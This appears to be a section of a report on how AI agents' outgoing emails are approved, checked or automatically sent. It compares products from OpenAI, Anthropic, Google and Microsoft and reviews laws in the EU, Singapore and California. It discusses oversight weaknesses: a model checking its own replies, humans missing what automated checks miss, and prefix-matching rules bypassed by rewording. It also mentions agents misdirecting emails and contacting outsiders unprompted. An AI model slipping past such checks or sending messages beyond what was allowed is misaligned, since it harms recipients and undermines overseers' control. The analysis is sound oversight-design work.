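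A firm could combine an automatic check with draft-only access by saving flagged messages as drafts and sending the rest. In Perera's demonstration, which works roughly this way, a model writes each reply and marks whether it touches a sensitive topic or makes a promise that the firm can't take back. Fixed rules then send or hold the reply based on those marks and a list of known contacts. When Perera's team sent three test emails, the system held the replies about a refund and a fee waiver and sent the reply to an ordinary question. The same model writes and checks each reply, which is a weakness. Checking with a separate model would be safer, for the same reason that Anthropic withholds Claude's explanations from its check.

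Users can also combine auto mode with human approval of particular actions. Anthropic lets them write "ask" rules, which apply before the automatic check and always prompt for approval. A firm could use these rules for public posts and leave everything else to the check. But a rule that matches only the start of a command can miss the same command written another way, so the firm should test its rules with several versions of each command.

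A second safeguard may catch fewer bad messages than its own catch rate would imply. Suppose an automatic check catches 80 of 100 bad messages, and people who read the outbox during a delay would catch 30 per cent of bad messages on their own. If people's mistakes were unrelated to the check's, they would catch six of the 20 it missed. But a message that the check misses may also look harmless to a person. Anthropic's testers caught only about 5 per cent of the dangerous commands that an automatic check had missed, and at that rate people would catch one of the 20.

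A volume cap works better alongside an automatic check, because it doesn't depend on anyone recognising a bad message. If the check misses one misleading offer to a customer, it will probably miss the next 50 copies too. With a cap of five messages an hour and someone reading the log every hour, only about five customers would receive the offer before someone could stop it.

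## What products and laws require now

In 2025, OpenAI trained its agents to ask their users before sending an email. By late 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic offered settings that let software decide which messages a person sees before they are sent. The law allowed this. The EU, Singapore and California all have rules or guidance relevant to AI-written messages, but none requires a person to approve every message.

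### OpenAI's settings

Operator, an agent OpenAI released in January 2025, used a web browser by reading screenshots and controlling a mouse and keyboard. OpenAI first tested a version without safeguards on 100 tasks of the kind it expected from users. Its *Operator System Card* (2025) reports 13 mistakes, eight of them easy to reverse. The other five included an email to the wrong recipient and a wrongly dated reminder to take medication.

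OpenAI trained Operator to ask before certain actions, such as buying something or sending an email. In one example, Operator writes a user's email requesting a password reset, then asks whether to send it. On email sites, a "watch mode" also paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the page.

In a test of 607 tasks, OpenAI's Operator asked for confirmation in 92 per cent of the cases where it should have. This measure, called confirmation recall, covers only how often the agent asks, not how often the user then notices the problem, which is the catch rate. OpenAI says confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90 per cent. That is nearly the same as the recall, so OpenAI seems to assume that users catch almost every mistake they are asked about. If users caught only 45 per cent, as people did with the shortest descriptions in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, confirmations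 would stop about 41 per cent of mistakes.

ChatGPT agent, which succeeded Operator in July 2025, has a broader set of tools but kept the confirmations and watch mode. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives an overall recall of 91.0 per cent, which OpenAI calls an underestimate because the test wrongly counted many correct runs as failures. For "high-stakes communications", recall was 99.9 per cent.

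If the 91 per cent rate held for ordinary email, an agent that sent 200 emails a week would send 18 of them without asking, which is too many for blanket approval. At 99.9 per cent, it would send about one email every five weeks without asking. ChatGPT agent was therefore much closer to reliable graded approval than to reliable blanket approval, though a lot depends on which communications OpenAI counted as high-stakes.

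Both agents asked for approval because OpenAI had trained them to. In OpenAI's developer kit, ordinary software holds the tool call until someone answers, so the check doesn't depend on the model's behavior. Gillespie's misdirected card details may show the weakness of relying on training.

ChatGPT can now also send email through apps that connect it to a Gmail or Outlook account. Michael and Roesner had found no way to turn approval off in its ordinary chat mode, but OpenAI has since added ways to do so. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four settings:

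- "Always ask" covers both reading and making changes.
- "Allow read actions" lets ChatGPT read freely but makes it ask before any change.
- "Allow low-risk actions" also lets it make changes that OpenAI's system considers low-risk.
- "Allow all actions" removes the additional prompts for supported actions.

The "Allow low-risk actions" setting applies unless a policy for the account, workspace, app or connection overrides it. OpenAI says that sending an email, message, comment or invitation "may require additional review", as may purchases and changes to sharing settings.

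Because of the word "may", a user can't predict what ChatGPT will do with a particular email. It might treat a thank-you note to a supplier as low-risk and send it, or it might ask first because nobody can take an email back. OpenAI names three things that can make an action risky: an effect on another service, the exposure of sensitive information, and difficulty in undoing it. Every email affects another service and is hard to undo, so if either were enough, no email would be low-risk and the setting would require approval for every email. OpenAI doesn't say how it weighs the three factors, or whether it considers an email to a stranger riskier than one to a colleague. If ChatGPT considers an email risky, it may refuse to send it instead of asking.

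A ChatGPT user who wants to approve every email can choose "Allow read actions" for the connected email account without changing the settings for other accounts. ChatGPT will then ask before it sends an email or makes any other change in that account. None of the four settings applies only to messages to outsiders.

The approval request could also show more of the message. In TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature*, the journalist Graham Barlow describes a box that explained what ChatGPT was about to do and offered "Allow" and "Deny". Barlow had let ChatGPT write the email and had to click "Details" to read it. A hurried user could approve the email without reading it.

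Companies have different options. OpenAI's *Kawalan pentadbir, keselamatan dan pematuhan untuk pemalam dan aplikasi*, the Malay edition of a guide for administrators, lists "Always ask", "Any changes", "Important actions" and "Never ask" for workspaces, although not every workspace or app offers all four. "Important actions" covers anything that could have a "meaningful effect outside ChatGPT", which raises the same question about thank-you notes. These options apply to conversations. When a company builds agents for its staff, each agent's builder decides when it asks, within the company's policies.

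### Anthropic's move to automatic checking

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode, its automatic check, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. On 22 October, it announced that most other Claude apps would follow the next week on the same plans. It promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing their default.

Anthropic's published evidence for the change is about Claude Code. The company says it used what it learned to strengthen auto mode in all its products, but an experiment in which testers miss dangerous commands doesn't show how well a model judges an email to a supplier. The evidence for the new default is therefore weaker for email users than for programmers.

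In an earlier version of the Gmail instructions on its support pages, Anthropic said that Claude asks for approval by default before it sends, replies to or forwards an email. The current version has an exception for auto mode, and the exception also applies to sharing files from Google Drive. Even before this change, TechRadar reported a flood of worried replies to Anthropic's announcement that Claude could send Gmail messages, although the company had stressed that users control when Claude needs approval.

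That control depends on two settings, and the way they combine is easy to misread. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*, a guide to the company's agent for office work, explains that the user picks a mode for the conversation and a permission for each tool. For a tool that sends email, the results are:

| Permission for the tool | Manual mode | Auto mode | Skip mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Always allow" | Sends | Sends, usually with no check | Sends |
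| "Needs approval" | Asks the user | Sends unless the check flags it | Sends |
| "Always ask" | Asks the user | Asks the user | Asks the user |
| "Blocked" | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

In auto mode, a tool marked "Needs approval" goes through an automatic check instead of needing a person's approval. "Always allow" removes that check too, unless the tool's maker has marked the tool as destructive, as they might for one that deletes data. A user who once clicked "Always allow" to stop prompts about routine emails may therefore have no safeguard left on any email sent with that tool.

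The "Always ask" setting comes closest to requiring approval for every email, and Anthropic suggests it for a tool that sends email. The setting is still rolling out, and clicking "Always allow" later, even on a phone, overrides it. It also covers only the chosen tool, so the user would have to find and set every other tool that can reach outsiders, such as the one that sends calendar invitations.

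In Anthropic's Cowork, Claude must get explicit permission before it permanently deletes a file. Sending an email can't be undone either, but it has no prompt of its own by default. This may be because people send far more emails than they permanently delete files, so a prompt for each email would interrupt them more.

Claude has different rules in the workplace chat service Slack, where a user in a shared channel can ask it to do a task using the user's own email or calendar. In this feature, now in public beta, Claude asks the user before it first uses those accounts. The user can then choose to review every result before Claude posts it, or only those that a check flags as sensitive. The check looks for content such as passwords, pay, health information, legal advice and unannounced plans, and a company can add its own topics.

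Anthropic warns that this check doesn't account for whether other people in the channel have the same access as the user. Because it is based only on content, it could hold back a sales figure that everyone in the channel already knows, or let through a detail that looks harmless but that one colleague shouldn't see, like the mention of the Royal Marsden.

An administrator on the Enterprise plan can require people to review every message from Claude that draws on their own accounts, and individual employees can't switch this requirement off. It doesn't apply when Claude works with the channel's shared accounts instead. Many of the messages it does cover go to colleagues rather than outsiders.

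### Google and Microsoft

Google's personal agent, Gemini Spark, has stayed closer to the 2025 approach. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* says the agent is designed to ask for review and confirmation before it sends communications, makes purchases or submits web forms. Including web forms is sensible because a form on a supplier's website reaches the supplier just as an email does. Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* calls sending email a "high-stakes" action and makes no exception for minor messages such as thank-you notes.

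Google doesn't guarantee that these prompts will prevent every unwanted action. It also warns that users who are offline when a scheduled task runs may be unable to stop a mistake. With Anthropic's scheduled tasks, if a tool is set to "Always ask" and the user is away, Claude may wait for an answer or finish the task without the tool. An overnight email might therefore go out late or not at all.

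Google does treat insiders and outsiders differently in Workspace Studio's approval setting. Workspace Studio automates fixed sequences of office tasks, so it is easier to tell in advance which steps will share data outside the organisation.

Microsoft's office agent, Copilot Cowork, also asks for the user's approval before it sends an email or posts in its chat service, Teams. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork common questions* describes a prompt that previews the message and rates medium- and high-risk actions. The user can click "Send", cancel, or choose "Don't ask again", which skips the prompt for similar actions until the conversation ends.

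The time limit is a useful compromise, because a user who gets impatient for a moment doesn't remove the safeguard for good. Within a long conversation, though, approving a thank-you note this way might let a later email to the same supplier through, depending on what Copilot treats as similar. A preview version also had an "Approve All" button for when several requests were waiting. Microsoft told users to check the recipients and content each time, but such a button makes it easy to skip that check.

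Microsoft's *Explore how Cowork works* says only that Cowork "typically" pauses for approval before sending an email. Users can also tell the agent to keep outsiders off an email. One of Microsoft's sample prompts asks Cowork to email a draft agenda to the user's team, leave out external attendees and let the user review the email first. A written instruction is weaker than a rule in the mail system because the model can fail to follow it.

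### A research prototype with a stricter rule

A year earlier, Microsoft researchers had set out a stricter rule in *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), which describes an open-source agent for studying how people and agents work together. The paper notes that agents might contact outsiders unprompted, and gives the example of an agent filing freedom of information requests with government agencies.

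Developers label each type of action in Magentic-UI as always, maybe or never irreversible. The agent always asks for approval before actions labeled "always", such as uploading a file, and never before those labeled "never", such as scrolling. Clicking a button is labeled "maybe", because a click might open a menu or send an email, so a second model judges the particular click. Its instructions require human approval for a click that sends an email and for anything that could affect "external entities in any impactful way".

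Magentic-UI instructs its judging model to ask the user when it is unsure. Claude's auto mode also leans towards caution, but it first blocks the action and lets Claude look for another way. Magentic-UI therefore refers more of the doubtful cases to people and interrupts them more often. Those interruptions are easier to accept in a research prototype than in a product people use all day.

Even Magentic-UI's rule doesn't guarantee human approval of every message. It names email, but a model has to recognise that a click will send one, and it could make a mistake. Whoever runs the software can also make the rule stricter or looser, because the instructions are open source.

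### The settings compared

| Product and date | Default when the agent wants to send a message | Who can change it | Messages to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | Trained to ask before sending email | OpenAI, through training | No separate rule documented |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Trained to ask before sending email | OpenAI, through training | Highest recall for "high-stakes" messages |
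| Magentic-UI, July 2025 | A second model decides, with instructions to ask about email | Whoever runs the software | Impact on outsiders is a reason to ask |
| Copilot Cowork, June 2026 | Asks, with a preview | The user, for one conversation | The user can give instructions |
| Gemini Spark, August 2026 | Designed to ask | Google; users choose which apps it can reach | No separate rule documented |
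| ChatGPT apps, second half of 2026 | Sends if low-risk; otherwise may ask or refuse | The user or a workspace administrator | No separate rule documented |
| Claude apps, November 2026 | Automatic check on most plans; asks on Enterprise | The user, within limits set by the organisation | The check looks for data leaks |

OpenAI and Anthropic have loosened their approval defaults, while Google and Microsoft still describe a prompt before each email. None of these products has a documented default that depends only on whether the recipient is an outsider. A firm that wants that rule has to build it, for example with the allowlists that Nylas and AgentMail describe.

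### Does any law require approval?

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring human oversight by law, but its oversight rules cover only "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. Developers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the right training and authority. Under the Act, these people should also be aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

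Suppose a company uses an agent to screen job applications and email the rejections. The Act would require someone able to supervise the screening and overrule it, but not someone to read each rejection email. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the Act requires, with some exceptions, that at least two people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. So the Act does require human approval of individual results in some cases, but not for messages.

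The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring. Under either timetable, the duties do not cover the purchasing agent's emails to suppliers.

Singapore's framework for agentic AI, which IMDA published in January 2026, comes closer to requiring approval for every message, but it isn't law. It advises organisations to decide in advance which actions need a person's approval, including irreversible ones such as sending communications, deleting data and making payments. Read literally, this would require approval even for a thank-you note. But the framework lets each organisation set its own checkpoints according to risk, and it warns that people can come to trust a reliable system too much. A firm could follow it by requiring approval only for consequential messages,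 as long as it could explain how it chose them.

### Duties to disclose

The law covers telling recipients that they are dealing with AI more fully than it covers human approval of messages. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required developers of systems meant to interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious from the context. This duty clearly covers a support agent that chats with customers. It probably also covers an agent that corresponds with a supplier's staff by itself. It applies less clearly if a manager reads and sends each draft, because the supplier is then arguably dealing with the manager.

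If the disclosure works, recipients know to be more careful with what they read. A supplier who knows that an agent wrote an email might confirm a surprising order by phone. But disclosure doesn't stop an agent from revealing the sender's secrets, and it wouldn't have spared Rob Pike an unwanted email. The thank-you note he received was openly from an AI, and that was part of why it angered him.

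California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, requires a notice when a clinic, hospital or doctor's office uses generative AI to write to patients about their health, unless a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message. The notice must say that AI generated the message and explain how to reach a human. It must appear at the beginning of an email or letter and stay visible throughout an online chat. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt.

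The duty to disclose doesn't apply if a licensed or certified health professional has read and reviewed the message. This gives clinics a reason to have messages reviewed, but they can still send unreviewed messages if they include a notice.

The exemption makes sense if doctors catch the errors in the drafts they review. A doctor who corrects a draft and takes responsibility for it sends something close to an ordinary doctor's letter, and a notice might alarm the patient for no reason. But the doctors in Biro and colleagues' study missed most of the errors. If a Californian doctor read a draft, missed an error and sent it, the patient would get the error without the notice. Requiring the notice in every case would ensure that the patient was warned, though patients who saw it on every message might soon ignore it.

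The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The publisher must disclose that AI wrote the text unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. In that case, readers at least know who is responsible for any mistakes.

### Who answers for the message

Neither review nor disclosure determines who pays when a message causes harm. Air Canada had to compensate Moffatt even though no employee had approved the chatbot's answer, and a notice saying that a chatbot wrote it might not have changed the result.

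Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices* says users are responsible for anything Claude does on their behalf, including the messages it sends, and advises manual approval for actions that are hard to undo. A warning like this may make users more careful, but it doesn't settle what they would owe a stranger harmed by one of those messages.
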